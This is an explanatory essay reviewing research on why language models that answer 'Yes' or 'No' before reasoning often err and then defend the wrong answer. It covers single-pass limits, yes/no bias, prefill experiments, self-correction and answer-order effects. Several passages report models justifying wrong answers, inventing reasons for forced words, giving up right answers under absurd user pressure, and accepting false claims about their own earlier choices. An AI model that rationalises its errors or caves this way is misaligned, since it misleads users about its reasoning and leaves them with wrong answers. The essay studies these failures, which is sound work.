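In an informal trial of GPT-4o, an earlier model that OpenAI released in 2024, a forum user asked for 382 × 4837 and told the model to reply with the number alone. It never gave the right answer, 1,847,734, in 4,000 attempts. With a longer prompt that urged it to think about the problem "secretly", it was right once in 1,000 attempts and then not at all in 5,000 more. One success in 6,000 is too few to show that the longer prompt helped, and the trial used only one multiplication. A person can do this multiplication on paper in a few minutes, and GPT-4o could write out every step.

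Newer models do much better. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers and the same 1,000 expressions with five to seven nested operations. The prompt included ten solved examples, and the models were not allowed to write out any reasoning. These are the scores of eight of the models.

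| Model | Multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2* | 33.2% | 23.2% |

The providers of the models marked with an asterisk don't allow prefills, so Baherwani and colleagues could not force those replies to start with the answer, and they warn that this may have affected the results. They also had no control over how the providers ran the models. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it scored 90.6% on multiplication and close to zero on nested arithmetic. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking models, but the pattern within most rows is still informative. Most models did much worse on nested expressions than on multiplication, as one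 would expect if a single pass lacks sequential steps. A nested expression has to be worked out from the inside, while the products of the individual digits in a multiplication don't depend on one another. GPT-5.5 is the exception, and its scores suggest that at least one model can now solve problems of this length.

Saying whether a proposed product is correct is in one way harder than writing the product out. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits and usually takes several tokens, so the model gets several passes to produce it, but it gets only one pass to produce "Yes" or "No".

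On longer problems, models still do much worse without written reasoning. He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, with the largest model doing best. On the 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Part of the drop may occur because the models were trained to reason first, so being forced to answer without reasoning is unfamiliar.

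Some models also do better when the prompt includes filler tokens, which are text unrelated to the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, counting to 100 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic, but made no difference for Qwen3-235B. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports gains in two other open models. DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?". The paper also cites earlier experiments by Ryan Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

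Filler doesn't add sequential steps. The model processes all of it in parallel, which makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so the theory from He and colleagues implies that filler can't replace a real chain of reasoning on a problem that needs one. The gains from filler show that some wrong first answers come from too little working space. The model already had the facts, since the dots could not have supplied them. Filler placed before the question did not help in tests by Brauer and colleagues, which makes sense because those positions can't draw on a question that comes later. Extra working space may not explain all the gains, though, because Baherwani and colleagues found one setting in which filler still helped Qwen3-235B when they blocked the filler from drawing on the question.

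Brauer and colleagues also saw where some of the failures occurred. They asked DeepSeek V3 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and decoded the vectors inside the network at the filler positions. When the model was right, the two numbers appeared there first and their sum later. When it was wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the numbers but not added them in time.

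### What settles the verdict instead

A forward pass that hasn't finished the calculation still has to yield "Yes" or "No", so something other than the calculation decides which.

The model may choose its first word from memory. If "17 × 23 = 391" appeared often enough in its training data, it can answer correctly without dividing. Otherwise it may guess from simple features of the number. 391 is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't a multiple of 3, and about 62% of the numbers between 7 and 1,000 that pass these three tests are prime, so "Yes" is a sensible guess, though wrong. The rarity of primes favours "No" instead, and may have pulled GPT-4 towards that answer in the snowballing study. Two models that both failed to finish the division could therefore give opposite answers.

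Accuracy can also depend on how a question expresses negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found differences of up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, depending on whether they used a prefix, as in "incorrect", or the separate word "not".

Models may also lean towards one of the two words whatever the question, and several studies have found that they favour "No". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral questions, which offered the options A and B, with yes-or-no versions of the same questions. In English, the yes-or-no versions raised the number of answers equivalent to "No" by between 31% and 203% in the five models tested. In most of the models, the rise also appeared when the question asked whether they disagreed, where "No" means that they don't.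 People answering surveys, by contrast, tend to agree too readily. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models opposed statements about values more often when they had to choose between support and opposition than when they could answer on a continuous scale.

Newer models don't all lean towards the same answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it, and varied the order in which the prompt printed "yes" and "no". A model that leans strongly towards "No" will answer "No" to both questions. On a scale from −1 (always towards "No") to +1 (always towards "Yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, with −0.70 due to the word itself and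 −0.21 to the printed order. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same test. But when Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna had a preference of +0.42 for whichever option affirmed the statement, which did not show up in the simpler test.

Huang also found that the lean matters most when the model is undecided. The analysis gives the chance that a model endorses an action as

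$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is how strongly the model favours the action when asked for a rating, $m$ is the strength of the lean, $s$ is small for a decisive model, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The sign depends on whether the wording puts the lean for or against the action. Take $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$ as an example. If the model has no view ($\theta = 0$), changing the wording moves the chance of endorsement from 18% to 82%. If it has a firm view ($\theta = 0.9$), the same change only moves it from 95% to nearly 100%.

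Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so Huang's results don't show how many errors the lean causes. If factual questions work the same way, the lean would have little effect on questions the model can answer in one pass and a large effect on the rest.

A lean towards one answer can also distort a test score, as it did with the all-prime question set. To catch this, Hasan and colleagues measured accuracy separately on questions whose right answer was "Yes" and on those whose right answer was "No", and kept the lower figure, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Most of the 29 models they tested had a fixed lean, some towards "Yes" and others towards "No", and only 9 scored better than chance. Many questions required very little computation. In one, they told the model that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asked whether it is true that Savir might be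 there. A shortage of layers can hardly explain a wrong answer to that, so a lean can also decide the first word when the model has more than enough layers to work out the answer.

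## Does the model defend a wrong first word or take it back?

The model's first word becomes part of the input for every word that follows. The model can still take it back, for example by continuing a reply that begins "Yes" with "actually, no". But people seldom write like that, because they usually know their answer before they start and delete false starts before anyone else sees them. In most of the text that models learn from, the sentences after a "Yes" therefore support it. After "Yes, 391 is prime", a model trained on such text will tend to give "because" a higher probability than "wait".

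On this view, models defend wrong answers because they have learned to write coherent text. There are two other possible explanations. The model may be following the requested format, since a user who writes "Begin with Yes or No, then explain" is asking for an explanation of the answer given, and developers train models to do what users ask. Or the model may believe the answer, in the limited sense that it would give the same one however users asked the question. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

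| Explanation | Someone inserts the opposite word, with no request about format | Someone asks again in a new session | What should weaken the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent text | The model argues for the inserted word | The answer may change | Training on text that contains corrections |
| Requested format | The model is free to reverse the word | The answer may change | Dropping the request |
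| Real belief | The model returns to its own answer | The answer stays the same | Better knowledge |

More than one of these explanations may be true. The snowballing study is evidence that belief isn't the whole explanation, because the models rejected most of their false claims in a new session. It also suggests that models can defend a wrong answer without being asked for a particular format. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT justified their answer every time they were wrong, although no prompt had told them how to begin.

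### Swapping the answer

The cleanest test is to insert the opposite first word, No for Yes or Yes for No, and check whether the model's explanation supports it. The closest experiments mostly use choices with no right answer, or insert more than one word.

An early experiment shows that a model can write a solution to fit almost any answer when told to. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, needed wrong solutions to use in a debate. They gave ChatGPT a question with a wrong answer as a "hint" and told it to write a step-by-step solution using the hint. After repeated attempts, they had wrong solutions for about 99% of the questions. In one of their examples, four people share seven pizzas of eight slices each, so each person gets 14 slices. In its wrong solution, ChatGPT counts 14 slices in total and gives each person four, which doesn't follow from its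 own count. Because ChatGPT was told to use the wrong answer, the experiment doesn't show what it would do after making a mistake of its own.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) removes that problem by letting the model make the choice. The experimenters told two models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Every run had the same transcript up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and no particular choice existed yet. When it later had to name its choice, its answers were spread across the ten options. Once it had named one, it said it preferred that option in about 99% of runs, and its explanations matched that option too. In a control, the experimenters put a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, and the models gave that reason, which shows they could report a reason when there was one. In the other runs, the explanation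 can't have been why the model chose, say, option 8 over option 3, because the same state had led to both.

But none of the ten options was wrong, so the model could defend any of them without making an error. A better test starts the model's reply with an answer that goes against a preference it already has. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using 1,527 everyday choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice in all seven paraphrases. They then prefilled about 25 words of a reply arguing for the other option, stopped mid-sentence and let the model continue without hidden reasoning.

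Claude Opus 4.5, whose own choice was indie games, continued one such passage by praising blockbusters, then added that it leaned towards indie games itself. But the published figures imply that it went along with the inserted preference in at least 81% of cases. In 28% of cases, it went along but correctly said afterwards that someone else had written the text. In 12%, it returned to its own preference without recognising that someone else had written the text. So recognising an inserted answer is largely separate from rejecting it.

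The result also depended on where the inserted text appeared. When Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier reply and then asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference about a third of the time, compared with 48.6% when they inserted reasoning instead of an answer. It is apparently easier for the model to switch positions in a new turn or during unfinished reasoning than in the middle of an argument.

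As a control, the researchers inserted text that argued for the model's own preference. In all eight models tested, the odds of moving away from the inserted text were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the text opposed that preference than when it supported it. The models' preferences therefore brought some of the replies back, as the belief explanation predicts, but the effect was usually too weak to reverse a direct answer from Opus 4.5. The effect might be stronger for a well-known fact than for a taste in games. A lone "Yes" would also be easier to abandon than 25 words of argument.

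### Does a model disown words it did not write?

Anthropic's 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* examined the inside of the network to find what makes a model accept an inserted word as its own. The experimenters showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. They then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident.

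The experimenters then added a previously recorded pattern of network activity, one that represents "bread", to the activity at positions before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why it had come to mind. In one of the two published examples, it asserted its reason confidently, while in the other it noticed that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it. Adding the pattern only after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model's judgment therefore depended partly on what the network had been computing before the word appeared, not just on whether the word fitted the sentence.

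In the clown attack, the model produces the wrong "Yes" itself, so the word does come from its own earlier computation. If the same check operates there, the word would pass, and the model would disown its own mistakes less often than inserted ones. Experiments with prefills may then overstate how readily a model takes back its own first word. This is only a plausible extension, because the Anthropic experiment used random words and the effect was strongest in two models, Opus 4 and 4.1.

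The invented reason for "bread" is also a warning against asking a model why it gave an answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age, then revealed the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. The model that described the bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* found that explanations models write to fit a given answer often fail to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the models answer correctly by themselves.

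### Correcting its own mistake

A model may leave its error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it. To rule this out, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error in two places. When Llama's own reply to "What is 1 + 1?" already contained "The answer is 3" and the model could continue from there, it ended the reply without comment. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, Llama corrected the sum.

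Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%, because its recovery rate falls by three quarters. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before replying. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors and 448 harder problems with errors from real model output. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5%, and its Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

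When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. These are the shares of problems that four of the models eventually got right after an error in their own reply, averaged over the three sets.

| Model (reasoning off) | Error only | Error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% |
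| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% |

The models could evidently find most of these mistakes but didn't start looking for them. Tsui attributes this to the training data. In several common instruction-tuning datasets, the median reply contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", because people prefer polished answers. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were not about maths, although most of the tests were, so the model seems to have learned to correct itself rather than learned more arithmetic. This is the best evidence here for the coherent-text explanation, which predicts that a model will write corrections if it has read enough of them.

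However, a model can show this blind spot without defending its error. "The answer is 3" looks like a finished reply, so the model may stop there, whereas a wrong claim in a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of which turn it appears in. A model that has to explain its "Yes" can't stop there, and it could either correct the mistake or defend it in the explanation.

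The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to how many everyday errors a model could have caught. Tsui separately collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. This is a minimum, because a model might catch more with a better prompt, but it suggests that many natural errors survive because the model can't recognise them. Rejection rates were much higher in the snowballing study, probably partly because its method pointed the model to the single false claim.

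Models sometimes recover without help. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) introduced errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. Every model recovered in some cases, including those not advertised as self-correcting, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. After an error in the middle of a calculation, a model still has steps left to work through, and each one is another chance to notice that something is wrong.

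An ordinary chatbot can only correct a wrong first word later in its reply, but DiffusionGemma can change the word itself because it fills in a block of text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In an example from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the prompt asked for the answer first and then the reasoning. By the fourth step, the model's leading answer was 9, which was wrong. Over the next three steps, it finished the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In other cases, it settled on an answer while the reasoning was still changing.

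### Seeing its own earlier choice

Writing an answer may also make the model more confident in it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second turn, they told it that it could change its answer. They left its first answer visible half the time and otherwise replaced it with "xx". They also added made-up advice, presented as coming from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer.

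Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the answer was visible and Gemma got no advice either way, it never changed. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, measured from the token probabilities, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Gemma had learned nothing new about the city. The model's belief in an answer is therefore hard to distinguish from its commitment to it, because the written answer itself raises the probability the model later gives it.

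Gemma usually took back a first answer that was obviously wrong. Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was rereading the question and not just copying the answer it saw. On harder questions, a wrong answer is less obvious, and Gemma is less likely to change it.

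The preference for the visible answer vanished when the researchers told Gemma that the answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency. The experiment also fits a simpler explanation, which is that people in ordinary text tend to stand by their own statements and feel free to contradict others, and the model has learned this pattern.

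A user can also override a model's choice by misreporting it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models pick the better of two chatbot replies and give their reasons, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused and clear after being told it had preferred A.

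Wu then repeated the test with only the label of the model's choice in its first turn, and no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, though six still corrected it almost every time. A bare "Yes" may therefore influence a model's later answers less than a "Yes" followed by an argument. This would fit Valentin's suspicion that a single word is too little text to steer the rest of a reply.

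People make the same mistake. Wu had 50 participants compare pairs of chatbot replies, and on some pages secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and sometimes praised the rejected reply when justifying their choice.

### Mammoths and "both statements are false"

The LessWrong post on mammoths in December collects similar failures from ordinary use of ChatGPT. Its author asked whether two statements were both false: that the Earth revolves around the Sun, and that chameleons are mammals, though only the second is false. ChatGPT replied that both were false, because the Earth "orbits" the Sun. In another attempt, it began with "Yes, both statements are false" and then marked the first as true. When asked about three statements, including that 143 is composite, it commented on that one, "True, so this is false".

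In the last two replies, ChatGPT stated the facts correctly but did not take back its wrong verdict. Such a reply would be marked right if graded on its explanation and wrong if graded on its verdict.

The author blames answers that copy the wording of the question. Once ChatGPT has written "Both statements are", the most natural next word is "true" or "false", and "uh, wait, only one statement is false" sounds like speech rather than writing. ChatGPT made a similar mistake when asked whether "Black-capped" range more over Korea or China. The author meant kingfishers, which live in both countries. When ChatGPT began with "Black-capped Chickadees", which live in North America, it often went on to place them in Korea, but it always answered correctly when it began by pointing out that the name was ambiguous. Unlike in a test with swapped openings, the author didn't choose how each answer began,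 so whatever led ChatGPT to notice the ambiguity could also have led it to the right answer.

For the mammoths, the author considers several explanations:

- ChatGPT may be bad with time. But it correctly answered "No" for many other extinct animals, from Steller's sea cows to brachiosauruses.
- One-word answers may be the problem. But ChatGPT also said "Yes" when it was free to explain, and added that December was "part of their natural environment".
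- It may go along with whatever a question seems to assume. The author found many examples of this, including an account of the third child of Francis Bacon, who had no children.
- It may favour ideas that are common in its training text. There are many news articles about mammoths surviving on Wrangel Island thousands of years longer than people had thought, so "mammoths were still alive" is a familiar phrase.

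The author settles on the last explanation. When the question specified mainland mammoths, which excludes Wrangel Island, ChatGPT answered "No". This is also evidence against Scott Alexander's idea that chatbots misread "December", since they would then have made the same mistake with the other animals. The author thinks familiarity produces the "Yes" and the habit of self-justification produces the strange remark about December.

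The author says that telling ChatGPT to answer first and explain afterwards triggers this kind of failure "much more reliably", but gives no counts and mostly avoided doing it as "basically cheating". The author also reports that GPT-5 correctly answered every question GPT-4 had failed up to that point in the post, except "Was I alive last year?". GPT-5 reliably failed a later question that called for a one-word answer, saying "Yes" when asked whether brachiosauruses had gone extinct by the Triassic, a period that ended before they appeared. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT could use either model in these sessions and the author didn't always check which.

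### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, ChatGPT became known for its replies to questions about a seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists, but ChatGPT often said that it did and then tried to produce it. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes long replies full of wrong emojis and reversals, while Gemini and Meta AI gave the right answer without trouble.

The false "Yes" about the seahorse emoji probably reflects something like a real belief. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Theia Vogel, who points out that many people also think the emoji exists, and that this is a reasonable guess because so many other sea animals have one. A model that learned from such people would give the same answer in a new session, unlike GPT-4 with its false factors.

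The loop that follows has a different cause. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang. To write a token, the network builds a vector, and its last layer picks the token that best matches that vector. For this emoji, the network builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token matches, so the last layer picks the closest one, which is another emoji. On the next forward pass, the wrong emoji is part of the input, and the model writes that it was wrong and tries again.

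*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) argues that this is not an ordinary hallucination, since the model "knows what it wants to output but cannot output it". This fits the wrong emojis but not the "Yes", which is an ordinary false statement. The model also takes back the wrong emojis more easily than the "Yes". It rejects each emoji almost at once because the text now shows a fish where there should be a seahorse, but nothing in the text shows that the "Yes" was wrong until several attempts have failed.

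The same difference probably matters for a question like whether 391 is prime. If the model actually divides 391 by 17 after answering "Yes", its text will contain 17 × 23 = 391, which contradicts that answer. If it only states that no smaller number divides 391, nothing in the text will contradict the "Yes".

### How much taking it back helps

How much a model gains by changing its answers depends on three rates. Suppose the first word is right with probability $a$. Let $r$ be the chance that the model retracts a wrong first word during its explanation, and $d$ the chance that it abandons a right one. On a yes-or-no question, dropping a wrong answer leaves the right one, so the final answer is right with probability

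$$a(1-d) + (1-a)\,r.$$

An invented model with $a = 0.6$ and $d = 0.02$ ends up right 0.588 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 62.8% of the time if it retracts one wrong answer in ten, and 0.588 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 90.8% of the time if it retracts eight in ten. A reader or scoring program that looks only at the first word would find 60% accuracy in both cases.

If the model worked through a question as carefully in its explanations as in its reasoning, $r$ would be high on flips. A low $r$ on flips means the model mostly uses its explanation to defend its first word.

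Retraction helps only if the model takes back wrong answers sufficiently more often than right ones. The gain is $(1-a)r - ad$, which is positive when

$$\frac{r}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At $a = 0.6$, the model must be more than 1.5 times as likely to retract a wrong answer as a right one. At $a = 0.9$, it must be more than nine times as likely, because it has far more right answers that it could retract.

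Real models can fall short of this. *MatSciBench* (2025) had five models without hidden reasoning review their own answers to materials science questions. The reviews turned 233 wrong answers right and 342 right answers wrong, for a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. In 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong, the model had found a fault that wasn't there. The loss was largest on easy questions (2.6 points) and smallest on hard ones (1.1), which is consistent with the formula. The models reviewed complete answers in a separate step, so the rates may differ when an explanation follows a bare "Yes".

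Pressure from a user can raise $d$ much further. In debates that Wang, Yue and Sun ran in 2023, ChatGPT gave up between 22% and more than 70% of its right answers, depending on the test, often in response to absurd arguments. On school maths problems, it did so 35% of the time even when nearly all of its repeated attempts had reached the right answer. With a $d$ of 0.4, the invented model would reach only 68% accuracy, even if it retracted eight in ten of its wrong answers.

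Developers who train models to correct themselves face the same trade-off. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compared several training methods on two sets of maths problems. Some produced many corrections but lower final accuracy than the paper's own methods, which produced fewer corrections.

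## Does the instruction itself lower accuracy?

To isolate the effect of the instruction, an experimenter has to ask the same questions with and without it, because a model that gets a question wrong with the instruction might have got it wrong anyway. The closest experiments suggest that answering first lowers accuracy a lot when the answer takes several steps of calculation, and little or not at all on average when the model mainly has to recall a fact. Many individual answers can change even when average accuracy hardly does.

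### The ideal experiment

An ideal test would give one model the same questions under four conditions.

| Condition | Example | Reasoning before the verdict | Explanation after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reply | "Was 1900 a leap year?" | If the model chooses | If the model chooses |
| Answer-first | "Begin with Yes or No, then explain." | No | Yes |
| Reasoning-first | "Explain, then end with Yes or No." | Yes | No |
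| One word only | "Answer with a single word." | No | No |

Comparing the free reply with the answer-first reply shows how the instruction affects accuracy in ordinary use. The effect would have been small for the GPT-4 of 2023, which already answered first, but accuracy could fall further for a model that reasons before answering without being asked.

The answer-first and reasoning-first conditions both ask for a verdict and an explanation, so comparing them measures the effect of order. The one-word condition leaves no room for reasoning. An ordinary chatbot can't use an explanation it hasn't written yet, so its first word should be about as accurate in the answer-first condition as in the one-word condition. If the two differ substantially, the wording of the request must affect accuracy in some other way.

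The correct answer should be "Yes" for half of the questions on each topic and "No" for the other half. Otherwise, a change in the model's default answer will look like a change in ability, as it did with the primes. Hidden reasoning should be off so that the model doesn't reason before it answers. The experimenter should also separately record the opening word and the explanation's conclusion, since the two can differ.

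### Counting flips in both directions

Let $b$ be the number of flips and $c$ the number of questions that go the other way, from wrong reasoning-first to right answer-first. With $N$ questions, the difference in accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{reasoning-first}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{answer-first}} = \frac{b - c}{N}.$$

If $b$ and $c$ are both 150 out of 1,000 questions, the order changes 300 results, but average accuracy is the same in both orders. Counting only the answers that went from right to wrong would give a 15% failure rate and leave out the 150 questions on which answering first helped.

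The two counts also show how far to trust a difference in accuracy. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses

$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}.$$

If the order made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The value is 16 when $b = 70$ and $c = 30$, but only 3.2 when $b = 270$ and $c = 230$, although accuracy differs by four percentage points in both cases.

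Some flips would occur by chance even if the order of reasoning and answer had no effect. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right in either order, then in a single run about 16% of the questions will be right reasoning-first and wrong answer-first, and another 16% will be the reverse. Asking each question 20 times in each order largely solves this. A question that the model gets right 19 times reasoning-first and 4 times answer-first is a real flip, while a difference between 15 and 13 right answers could easily be luck.

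Even with random sampling turned off, trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's answers. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) gave ChatGPT 11,000 items from 11 tasks at temperature 0. Adding one space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, but accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% with the space at the beginning and to 78.4% with it at the end. It is therefore sensible to expect any rewording to change at least about 5% of answers, and a test of "Begin with Yes or No" should include a control with an irrelevant change of similar size.

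### Changing the order

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) is the study closest to the ideal experiment. It started from chatbots' well-known tendency to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and then defend the claim. Claude got the comparison right when asked normally and wrong when told to answer before reasoning.

Xie then gave four models several thousand multiple-choice questions, few of which were yes-or-no questions. One prompt asked for the correct option in the first sentence and the reasoning afterwards. Another asked for the reasoning first. Both left room for an explanation and differed only in the order. A third prompt contained neither request.

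Results on LogiQA, a set of logic problems written for people, show why both directions matter. Xie reports accuracy, how often the two orders led to the same answer, and how well the better order did when the answers differed. These figures imply roughly the following counts for the 1,000 LogiQA questions.

| Model | Right answer-first | Right reasoning-first | Different answers | Right only reasoning-first | Right only answer-first |
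|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 725 | 724 | 130 | 48 | 49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 604 | 622 | 342 | 127 | 109 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 680 | 655 | 241 | 69 | 94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 627 | 612 | 219 | 66 | 81 |

(The last two columns don't add up to the number of different answers because the model sometimes chose a different wrong option in each order.)

Three of the four models did slightly better when they answered first. Claude's accuracy was almost identical in the two orders, but it changed its answer on 13% of the questions. Xie asked each question only once in each order, so we can't tell how many of these answers would have changed if the same prompt had been repeated.

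Whether answering first lowered accuracy depended on the kind of question. On MMLU, a broad exam that includes mathematics and science, reasoning first raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points for Claude, 5.5 for Gemini and 5.7 for Llama. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Claude, Llama and GPT-4o-mini did better when they answered first, by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Xie suggests that answering first suits questions of common sense and factual knowledge, while reasoning first suits problems that need several steps.

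Claude's replies to two TruthfulQA questions show that it can be wrong whether it answers first or reasons first. One was whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When Claude answered first, it said no, then mentioned the Nigerian laureate Wole Soyinka but argued that his prize didn't count as the country's. When it reasoned first, it identified Soyinka and answered yes. The other question was when to watch out for vampires. Claude correctly said that vampires aren't real when it answered first, but when it reasoned first, it went through vampire folklore and answered "at night".

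Comparing the answer-first prompt with the third prompt, which didn't specify an order, comes closest to measuring the effect of the instruction itself. Asking for the answer first lowered MMLU accuracy from 86.2% to 83.8% for Claude and from 81.4% to 76.4% for Llama, but only from 71.7% to 71.4% for Gemini. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama's accuracy from 65.9% to 69.0% and changed Claude's by only 0.3 points. The published examples told the model to mark its choice at the end of the reply. If Xie scored that mark, a model could begin with a wrong answer, correct it and still be marked correct, so the scores may understate how often the first answer was wrong.

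The effect is much larger when the answer is a number that takes some calculation. For *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), Yu, Fu and colleagues wrote 1,000 problems, each with a few numbers hidden in a long passage and a formula to apply to them. The formulas ranged from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W. As in Xie's study, they changed only the order of the reasoning and the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 91.8% right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it had to answer first.

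A yes-or-no version of these problems would show a much smaller drop in accuracy. A model that can't calculate a number will almost never guess it, but it will guess "Yes" or "No" correctly about half the time. If Qwen worked out the answer in the same 91.8% and 29.4% of cases and guessed in the rest, its scores would be about 96% and 65%.

Yu and colleagues also tested LLaDA, which, like DiffusionGemma, can settle the answer after the reasoning even when the answer comes first on the page. Putting the answer first lowered LLaDA's accuracy only from 69.0% to 57.3%. When the researchers forced it to write from left to right, its accuracy fell more, from 64.0% to 47.2%. Since the model and the questions were the same, this is good evidence that part of the harm comes from having to settle the answer before the reasoning. The rest of the gap between LLaDA and Qwen must have other causes, such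 as their training.

Changing the order of answer and explanation can affect a model's answers without reducing its ability. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with pictures in which the prompts differed only in this order. In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption. The first picture was correct in 200 questions and the second in another 200.

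| Correct picture | Right reasoning-first | Right answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Second | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

Average accuracy changed by one point, but the published agreement rates imply that about 124 of the 400 answers changed. The model chose the first picture about 58% of the time when it reasoned first, but only about 30% of the time when it answered first (assuming that it always named one of the two). Answering first mostly changed which picture the model favoured. Accuracy would have fallen by 29 points on a test in which the first picture was always correct, and risen by 27 on one in which the second was always correct.

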